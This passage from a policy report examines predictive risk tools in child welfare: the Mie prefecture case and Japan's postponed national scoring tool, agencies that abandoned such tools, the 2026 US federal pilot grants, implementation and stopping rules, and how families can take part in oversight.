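Kishimoto and Kudo (2025), in *A look back at media coverage of AI for child abuse assessment*, corrected the sequence of events. Staff made their decision first, and the AI result of 39 percent appeared the next day, more than a year before the girl's death. Nobody updated it afterwards. The official review, Mie Prefecture's *三重県児童虐待死亡事例等検証委員会報告書* (2024), found that the result had played almost no part in the decision. Login records contained no sign that the caseworker or a manager had looked at it that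 day.

The review found the serious failures elsewhere. Staff did not examine the places where the girl was supposed to have hurt herself, and on the risk form they ticked "no" for things they had not checked. She stopped coming to nursery in July 2022. By December the centre knew about the long absence and a missed health check, and the nursery had asked for a home visit, but nobody from the centre went to see her. The centre did not realise until 17 May 2023, nine days before she died, that it had not seen her for about ten months.

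The figure of 39 percent also deserved little trust. The system calculated it from the items on the risk form, so the unchecked boxes probably lowered it. The figure also reflected what centres had done in the past, which depended on more than how much danger a child was in. Mie's two shelters have places for 35 children, and Kishimoto and Kudo note that centres often cannot protect a child because no place is free. If full shelters had kept staff from protecting similar children before, the system would give the next child a lower percentage, even if she was badly hurt.

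Mie kept the tool. The review recommended a better system, training and more use in practice, and the prefecture's prevention plan includes an instruction that staff check the AI's risk assessment thoroughly. A death that the press had blamed on too much reliance on AI therefore led to a policy of consulting it more. This could help if staff enter what they have verified, but a visit is what might have saved the girl, and the prefecture now requires staff or a partner agency to see every child on the centres' caseload.

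The national tool was a separate project. After earlier deaths, ministers decided in 2019 to speed up development of AI for judging urgent cases, and from 2021 the government spent about 1 billion yen on it. The developers trained the tool on about 5,000 records. Staff answered 91 questions, and the tool returned a protection score and a recurrence score from 0 to 100.

Nomura Research Institute ran the final test in the autumn of 2024 and described it in *児童相談所業務におけるデジタル技術の利活用の在り方に関する調査研究事業* (2025). Ten local authorities supplied 100 past cases. Staff held mock emergency meetings and entered into the tool what the centre had known at the time. Senior staff then judged whether the scores were reasonable.

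| Senior staff's verdict on 100 cases | Protection score | Recurrence score |
|---|---|---|
| About right | 37 | 49 |
| Too low | 41 | 36 |
| Too high | 13 | 7 |
| Range too wide to be useful | 8 | 3 |
| Unclear | 1 | 5 |

The main problem was the form's questions. Staff ticked the same box for a graze as for a set of old and new bruises, and another box covered both one minor past report and a string of serious ones. The form had no place to record a child's fear of a parent, weight loss that fell short of the clinical cut-off, or grandparents who could take the child in. The evaluators concluded that more training data would not make the tool as accurate as they wanted, because the data left out the facts staff had based their decisions on.

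Senior staff compared the tool's score with the centre's own view of the risk, so the test measured disagreement, and in some cases the staff may have been wrong. *Japan postpones deploying AI tool to detect child abuse* (Sakamaki, 2025) therefore goes a little too far in reporting that the tool was incorrect in about 60 percent of cases. The centres had also picked the cases to cover different kinds of abuse and decision, so the percentages may not hold for ordinary work. Still, the explanations for the low scores are specific, and a tool that cannot distinguish a graze from repeated beatings should not guide an emergency decision.

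The evaluators set three conditions for a national launch. The scores had to be reasonably accurate, no high-risk case could receive a low score, and staff had to be able to use the tool in the time they had. The tool more or less met the third condition and failed the other two. No method can meet the second condition, including the judgement of experienced staff, so applying it strictly would rule out every tool. The evaluators gave more persuasive reasons for caution. By 2023, 48 percent of child welfare officers had been in the job for less than three years, and centres feared that a wrong score would give these officers a false first impression that they could not correct.

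Japan's Children and Families Agency announced in December 2024 that it was postponing the launch, and the national press reported it the following March. The agency turned to software that transcribes and summarises interviews. In a time study of eight offices, officers spent between 31 and 60 percent of their time on inquiries and paperwork, and between 8 and 18 percent on interviews and home visits. Help with notes could give officers more time to see children, which the Mie centre had failed to do. In its *Notice of Procurement* (2026), the agency sought a contractor for AI tools at the centres nationwide.

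The agency may return to prediction, because it also hopes to train later tools on written case records. Including text did not improve the English models, though language models have improved greatly since 2020. Written notes could record how bad a bruise was, but they would also contain the officer's opinion of the mother.

### When an agency should stop, and who can make it

| | Reason given for stopping | Who decided | What followed |
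|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Unreliable predictions | A new director | Better links between investigations |
| Oregon | Racial disparities; no fit with the new process | The agency's managers | Structured Decision Making |
| Hackney | Data too uneven to be useful | The council | No like-for-like successor |
| England, four councils | No model reached the threshold | The researchers, before any use | A call for others to publish results |
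| Japan, national tool | Scores too often at odds with staff's judgment | The agency, on a panel's advice | Software for interview notes |

Families had no formal part in any of the decisions to drop these tools. Oregon was the only place to give unfairness as a reason, and it offered the public the least evidence. The others stopped because the tool did not work as intended, which is easier for an agency to admit when the tool comes from a vendor or a predecessor. In Illinois, Walker did not have to defend Sheldon's program, and Japan's Children and Families Agency, created in 2023, had inherited its tool from the health ministry.

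Kishimoto and Kudo argue that projects are hard to cancel in Japan because government is assumed not to make mistakes and because a cancelled project damages the careers of those in charge. They recommend that officials plan for withdrawal from the start by setting criteria for continuing or stopping. That would have saved a good deal of money on the national tool. Its main fault was in the questionnaire, and officials could have found it in 2021 by giving ten centres a paper version and asking whether it included everything they needed to decide an old case. They had even earlier warnings from a December 2020 survey, which found that over nine-tenths of the centres that answered did not analyse their own case data, and that only about a tenth of those using risk forms did anything to make staff fill them in consistently.

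In Illinois, the managers who received the first alerts could have stopped the program, as could Eckerd, which knew what the scores meant. In Oregon, an outside body with access to the data could have determined whether the tool was unfair, which would have given the state grounds to end it sooner or keep it. A parent could have done neither, because she would have needed to know that a score existed and see how the tool treated other families.

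A useful stopping rule must therefore name a measure, a limit, a date and someone outside the project who can enforce it. An agency might, for example, have an independent analyst check after a year whether children whose reports staff closed have been harmed less often than before, and whether any group of families now faces more fruitless investigations. If the results miss the limits, the agency would drop the tool unless a board that includes parents votes in public to keep it. Dropping the tool should be the default, because otherwise managers can always ask for another year of data. The agency should also suspend a tool at once for some faults, such as the wrong scores that Allegheny's hotline displayed for 17 months.

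Agencies should compare a risk tool with what staff achieve without it. For the same reason, a rule for when to stop using a tool should require the agency to measure the replacement by the same standard. If an agency drops a score because it is unfair but doesn't check whether the new process is fairer, it cannot know whether families are better off.

The rule should also require a count of how often staff look at the result. Mie already had login records, and a monthly check of them would have shown managers that the people making decisions about children were not opening the analysis the prefecture had paid for.

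## The US pilots funded in 2026: implementation plans and stakeholder engagement

In August 2026 the US government chose ten child welfare agencies to share $6 million for testing predictive models. Their projects began on 30 September, so there are no results yet. These agencies can decide what a model is for, and what would make them abandon it, before anyone sees a score, whereas Illinois and Oregon had to judge tools that staff were already using.

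### What the federal money pays for

The money comes from the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the part of the federal health department that funds child welfare. Few American agencies use predictive models. Of the 21 state and local agencies at ACF's December 2025 roundtable on them, only four came from states where any county used one, according to StateScoop. *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026), the press release that opened the competition on 28 May, presents the grants as a way to expand county-tested tools to whole states.

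Agencies had until 13 July to apply. StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* reports 21 applications from 20 jurisdictions. The winners were Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation, a tribal government in Oklahoma. Each gets about $600,000 for three years. Some will score hotline calls, while others will use models to improve foster placements, find children permanent homes sooner or reduce paperwork. Alex Adams, who heads ACF, said the projects all focus on "decision support, not decision making", but the rise in foster placements in Northampton County showed that this is less reassuring than it sounds.

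The funding notice, the Administration for Children and Families' *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), requires agencies to engage families and community groups in the design and oversight of a model, and to combine the model with professional judgment. Agencies must also explain how they will recalibrate it, how they will set risk thresholds and check that these suit the area, and when staff can override the result. Recalibrating means working out new weights for the same variables after the population or the records have changed, which would help with a problem like Allegheny's altered diagnosis categories. But the newest records come from decisions that the model has already influenced, so recalibration can also strengthen a feedback loop, and the notice has no rule about that.

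Reviewers could give an application up to 120 points, of which only 10 were for the evaluation plan. Applicants could earn as many points from a bonus for joining A Home for Every Child, an ACF initiative that aims for one available foster home per child in care. The bonus probably separated few applicants, since every state has now joined. Applicants had to explain how they would keep the project going after the federal money ends, but did not have to measure how well staff were doing before the launch or say what result would make them stop.

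Evaluation is also expensive. Two outside evaluations at the price Allegheny paid for its first tool would use roughly two-thirds of one of these grants.

### The ban on diversity spending and racial disparity

As far as the law permits, agencies may not spend the grant on diversity, equity, inclusion or accessibility activities. The ban also covers "DEI- or DEIA-related research", which the notice does not define, and ACF considered compliance with the ban when choosing whom to fund. Yet reviewers awarded points for experience with "ethical and equity considerations", and applicants had to describe their team's expertise in reducing bias.

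An agency could reasonably conclude that comparing a model's errors by race is ordinary testing. The notice also bars activities that discriminate by race, which an agency can hardly check for without looking at race. But a cautious lawyer might advise leaving the comparison out, because including it could put the grant at risk and omitting it is unlikely to bring a penalty.

Suppose a model wrongly flags 64 of 800 white families and 36 of 200 Black families. The overall rate is 10 percent, but it is 8 percent for white families and 18 percent for Black families. An agency could satisfy the notice's monitoring rules by reporting only the overall rate, without anyone learning about the gap.

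The ban could also weaken the supporters' case. The Administration for Children and Families' *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), an issue brief supporting these models, lists smaller disparities among their potential benefits. Much of the evidence for that claim comes from Allegheny, where Rittenhouse and colleagues compared investigations by race. Without such comparisons, the pilots cannot show whether the benefit occurs elsewhere.

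The ban covers only the grant money, so an agency could pay for the comparison with other money. This should be cheap, because an analyst who already has the scores and outcomes only needs to split them by race. Recruiting an advisory panel is harder. Black families are over-represented in many agencies' investigations, and an official might regard an effort to include Black parents as a diversity activity. An agency could avoid much of this problem by recruiting parents who have been through an investigation, whatever their race.

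### Matching children in Indiana and finding families early in Nebraska

Indiana's project will match children with foster families. The Indiana Department of Child Services' August announcement, *DCS to receive grant from ACF* (2026), describes predictive risk models in general terms and does not mention matching. Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026) reports that the algorithm will look for patterns in successful past placements and try to repeat them. Staff and foster parents will see the results on a new screen, and staff will be able to reject a match. The department's rules on confidential information currently limit its use of AI, but its chief of staff, Harmony Gist, expects that to change during the three years.

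A bad match can be very hard on a child who has to move again, so there is a good case for improving a process that Gist describes as unstructured and based on intuition. A false alarm in matching also doesn't trigger an investigation. But the model still needs a proxy for a good placement. If that proxy is whether the placement lasted, the model will count a child who was unhappy and kept quiet as a success. It also learns only from matches that staff chose, so it has no data on how a child would have done with a family that nobody considered.

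Foster parents who see the results may turn down a teenager rated a poor match, and the teenager may then wait longer for a home. Hotline scores do not create this risk. Indiana had nearly 11,500 children living away from home in October 2026, and the number of foster homes there has been falling faster than the number of children in care. In 2025, 228 children stayed in a department office for more than 23 hours. Better matching may help the children who get a foster home, but it does not help those for whom there is no place.

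Family-Match, an earlier matching tool, had mixed results. The nonprofit Adoption-Share offered it to agencies seeking adoptive parents, and a researcher who had managed algorithms for the dating site eharmony helped create it. An Associated Press investigation published in The Independent found that two states had dropped the tool, while agencies in Florida were more positive. Indiana could learn from both groups before it writes its own definition of a good match.

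Nebraska's plan is much broader. Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (2026) describes a statewide system to support decisions about intervention, placement, reunification and services. The state also wants to combine data from several sources to identify families at risk "before a crisis occurs". The announcement doesn't specify whether these are families already in contact with the agency, as in New York, or families nobody has reported, as in Hello Baby. The two uses need very different justifications. Nebraska will build and maintain the system itself, so no vendor can refuse to explain how it works.

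### Arguments for and against the pilots

Supporters point to weaknesses in existing methods. ACF's issue brief describes manual risk forms as slow, error-prone and poor at prediction, whereas a model uses records the agency already has and treats them the same way every time. The Foundation for Research on Equal Opportunity, a think tank, argues in a paper on child protection that a system "cannot protect what it cannot see" (FREOPP (2026)). It also asks whether staff should keep making life-and-death decisions without all the available information.

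This argument is strongest where staff cannot find or absorb the records. Staff in the second Colorado trial already had access to the records, so agencies should also try summarising the file better, which would not need a prediction.

Keddell (2026), in *Predictive risk decision-making tools in child welfare*, summarises critics' view that scores based on past records entrench social bias. Linda Spears, head of the Child Welfare League of America, a coalition of child welfare organisations, told Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* that a tool can be useful but "will not fix all of the things that contribute to poor decisionmaking", especially during a staffing crisis.

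Whether the grants would be better spent on caseworkers depends on the size of the agency. Assuming a caseworker costs $100,000 a year, one grant would pay for two caseworkers for three years. Two more caseworkers would make little difference to families across Texas, while a model could be applied to every call to the state's hotline. In a small tribal agency, two experienced caseworkers might do more good than a model.

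ACF's goal of one foster home per child could also distort how people judge the pilots, because officials plan to track them alongside data on that initiative. A state with 100 children in care and 80 homes can reach the target by recruiting 20 foster families or by removing 20 fewer children from their parents. Removing fewer children is good only if those children are safe at home, and the ratio is the same whether or not they are. So the pilots need a separate measure of harm to children who stay with their parents.

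### What a sound implementation plan contains

Implementation science studies why new practices succeed or fail in organisations. One of its most widely used frameworks, the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research, covers the new practice, conditions outside and inside the organisation, the people involved, and the process of introducing the change. A plan that deals only with the model leaves out most of these factors. In Mie, for example, nobody seems to have looked at the model's result on the day it mattered, and a more accurate model would not have changed that.

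*Considerations for Implementing Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (Roberts, O'Brien and Pecora, 2018) gives agencies twelve pieces of advice. It was written for Casey Family Programs, a foundation that works to reduce the need for foster care, and the funding notice's rules on monitoring follow its wording closely. Its advice and that of Chadwick Center and Chapin Hall cover most of what a plan needs, though both give little guidance on baselines. The following example shows how the parts of a plan work together in an invented county that receives 1,000 referrals a month and investigates 400.

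The county begins with the decision it wants to improve and evidence that something is going wrong. Roberts and colleagues point out that an agency can sometimes answer its question better with case reviews, interviews or focus groups than with a model. For example, if reviewers read 200 closed referrals and find that the screener overlooked earlier reports about the family in 30 of them, a score that summarises family history might help. The score would not help if they find instead that investigators arrived late because each had 40 open cases.

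Chadwick Center and Chapin Hall recommend offering evidence-based voluntary services to the families the model picks out. Chapin Hall's *Using Predictive Analytics to Improve Outcomes in Child Welfare* adds that a model should direct attention to families without imposing extra requirements on them. Roberts and colleagues also want the threshold to match what staff can handle. If the law requires the county to investigate 250 of its 400 families whatever their scores, it has 150 visits left. A threshold that flags 200 other families would force staff either to rush visits or to override the rule at least 50 times a month. One that flags 100 leaves 50 visits for families about whom a screener has information the model doesn't use.

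The plan then names who sees the score and when. It should also list who may not see it and how the computer system enforces this, because a rule in a manual is weak if any caseworker can open the notes that contain the score. The county must also choose whether to show the score before or after staff discuss the family, the two timings used in Colorado.

Roberts and colleagues recommend training both managers and staff before the launch, with later sessions for new recruits and refreshers. They leave open whether staff should be told why a family scored high. Workers learn nothing from a score without reasons, but the reasons could bias them. The county could test this in training with its own closed cases, where wrong scores would harm nobody. Half the trainees would see only a score, and the other half would also see the main reasons for it. Some scores would be deliberately wrong, and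 the county would check which group noticed more of the errors.

Override rules set out who can depart from the score, in which direction, and how quickly a supervisor must respond. Roberts and colleagues suggest that workers record why they disagree and that the agency track these cases. The records are useful only if someone reads them, because they can expose faults that accuracy statistics might never reveal. Developers would find such a fault if, for example, workers gave the same reason for 40 overrides in one month, such as a man in the family's records having moved out years ago.

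The county also needs a baseline, meaning a measure of how staff perform before the launch. It can take this from old records, but it must choose the measure in advance and check that it has enough cases. A common rule of thumb for the number of cases needed in each period is

n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the average rate over the two periods and d is the change the county wants to be able to detect. This gives about a four in five chance of detecting a real change of that size. Suppose that children enter foster care within six months after 3.0 percent of closed referrals, and the county hopes to reduce this to 2.4 percent. Then p is 0.027 and d is 0.006, so it needs about 11,700 closed referrals before the launch and as many after it. At 600 closed referrals a month, that is nearly 20 months on each side. To finish within a three-year grant, allowing six months to follow the last families,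 the county would have to launch within about ten months of getting the money.

Changes in a more common outcome can be detected sooner. To detect a fall from 60 to 55 percent in the share of investigations that end without any services, the county needs about 1,600 investigations in each period, or four months' worth. But that share depends on investigators' decisions and is a poor measure of whether children are safer. A sensible plan uses this measure for early warnings and judges the tool by the rarer outcome. Small agencies may never have enough cases to do that alone, so they would need to pool results with others, which the programme's monthly meetings could help to arrange.

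After the launch, the county monitors its staff's behaviour as well as the model's accuracy. Records of first and final decisions, and of who opened the score, would reveal if screeners had stopped reading the files, which the model's AUC would not. If new staff change their minds to match the score far more often than experienced staff do, managers should find out why before the experienced staff leave.

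The last part of the plan sets review dates and grounds for stopping, since agencies have withdrawn such tools before. Roberts and colleagues list twelve considerations, but none is about ending a project, even though their examples, from April 2018, include Eckerd's Rapid Safety Feedback, which Illinois had dropped four months earlier. They do recommend settling who owns the data and the analysis before signing a contract, and that is also the time to secure the right to leave without a penalty. Nebraska will have no such contract to end, but it will employ the people who built the system, and they may find it hard to recommend closing it.

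### Levels of engagement, from informing to refusing

"Engaging" families can mean many different things. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on urban policy, described citizen participation as a ladder of eight rungs, from manipulation to citizen control. A version with fewer rungs is enough for risk models.

| Level | What families and staff can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | Learn that a model exists and what it is for | Hello Baby's leaflet |
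| Consulted | Give views that the agency may ignore | Allegheny's community meetings |
| Advising | See proposals and results regularly, and comment before decisions | New York's advisory group, though its named partners do not include parents |
| Deciding jointly | Vote on the outcome, the data and the thresholds | An approval committee on which parents have votes |
| Refusing | Block a model, or keep their own family out of it | Hello Baby's opt-out, for individual families |

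Chadwick Center and Chapin Hall want a stakeholder group to weigh in on every decision, including which outcome the model predicts and which variables it uses, which is the advising level. Roberts and colleagues suggest a committee that approves models and stays in place when directors change. This could reach the next level if parents were voting members. But they describe engagement mainly as a way to create "understanding and buy-in", and an agency that wants only buy-in has little reason to ask whether it should build the model at all.

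The federal timetable made that question hard to ask. Applicants had about six and a half weeks between the announcement and the deadline to define a project's scope and intended use, so most families will join after the agency has promised to build something. The notice does offer a way to give families a firmer role, because it required applicants to submit signed agreements with cooperating organisations that set out each party's responsibilities and expected pay. A parents' group with such an agreement would be harder to ignore than one invited to a meeting. Agencies that applied without an agreement with a parents' group could still sign one now.

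Letting families opt out of risk scoring works only for some uses. A family can decline a home visitor or a housing voucher without putting anyone at risk, so an agency can also let it opt out of the scoring for those services. An agency cannot offer that choice when it screens hotline calls, because parents who were hurting a child would have the strongest reason to opt out.

Collective refusal is more contentious. Opponents can fairly object that a panel of 15 people has no mandate to overrule an elected government, and that a wrong veto would harm children in danger. Supporters can answer that parents under investigation are too few to have much influence in elections, so ordinary politics protects them badly. The Muscogee (Creek) Nation is in a different position because its own government runs the agency, while Black parents in Ohio are a minority of the voters who choose their government.

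A reasonable compromise would let a panel vote on a hotline model's thresholds and data but not forbid ranking altogether. The power to reject a model entirely seems justified for models that score families nobody has reported, because the agency doesn't otherwise have to make a decision about those families.

### What families and workers proposed

Anna Brown and colleagues held workshops with 83 people, including families involved with child welfare, agency employees and service providers, to learn what worried them about the use of algorithms in child welfare decisions. They published the results in 2019 in *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*. Much of the participants' discomfort with algorithms came from distrust of the existing system. The researchers, who included Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, recommended more transparency and better communication.

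That advice may make people more comfortable, but comfort is a doubtful goal if their distrust is deserved. Clearer leaflets won't stop an agency from wrongly removing children, and that is the change an affected parent needs.

For *Imagining New Futures Beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare* (2022), Logan Stapleton and colleagues held seven design workshops with 35 people who had been affected by the child welfare system or worked in it, and asked whether agencies should use predictive models at all. Participants feared that the models would continue or worsen existing problems. They suggested ways to reduce the harm, new uses of data that would support families, and alternatives that needed little or no technology.

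An agency could also examine its own work with the records it uses to rank parents. It could find out which offices investigate the most families without finding anything, or how long parents wait for a drug treatment place after a caseworker recommends one. This would raise fewer problems of consent, because the agency would be the subject of the analysis, and managers could act on the results without visiting any families.

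Another alternative is to score places. *Aligning a Household-Level Service Array Through a Jurisdiction-Wide Child Maltreatment Prevention Effort* (Green, Glass and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing an area into small squares and estimating the risk of maltreatment in each from past cases, violent crime, poverty and features such as bars and day-care centres. The riskiest squares, perhaps the top quarter, would get more voluntary services such as subsidised childcare and parental counselling. Families could use these services without being scored. As of September 2025, the researchers were still looking for a place to try the plan.

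Their plan would avoid some of the stigma of ranking parents, but it would still be subject to the feedback loop, since past cases partly reflect where investigators have looked. After several years of services, the researchers would model which combination of help would work best for each household. This would again involve predictions about individual families, though for a gentler purpose.

Engagement can also improve work that does not score families. In *Predictive analytics in child welfare*, the research firm Mathematica describes one of its own projects, an Arizona study that combined data analysis with advice from community councils. The study examined how different responses to reports might affect families, and helped the state direct prevention and treatment to newborns exposed to drugs and to families facing domestic violence.

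### What engagement cannot settle

Workshops can show which errors people find hardest to accept, but they can't replace testing, which shows how often a model makes those errors. Parents in Illinois could have objected to a 99 percent risk score as soon as they saw it, but only a test on old cases could show whether the ranking behind it had any value.

Panel members also have different interests. A father who lost his children after a false allegation may want a higher threshold for investigation, while a woman whose teachers reported her injuries three times before anyone came may want a lower one. Both have experience that the developers lack, but it is risky to assume that either speaks for a six-year-old who is being hurt at home and will not be at the meeting. A panel should include both adults who were abused as children and parents whom the agency investigated, though their interests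 will still conflict.

A panel of parents also cannot consent on behalf of other families. Fifteen parents may agree that a county should use mental health records, but another parent who was never asked may have told her therapist things she would have kept private had she known the county would use her records. Her privacy needs legal protection, which a panel's vote cannot replace.

Engagement also cannot make an agency keep to what it agreed. Parents on a panel may spend two years choosing a fair outcome for the tool to predict and a cautious threshold, and a new director may then quickly change the threshold. Agencies should therefore publish the agreed limits and require a public vote to change them. They should also pay parents for their time, as they pay the developers, and give them their own analyst to check the agency's figures.
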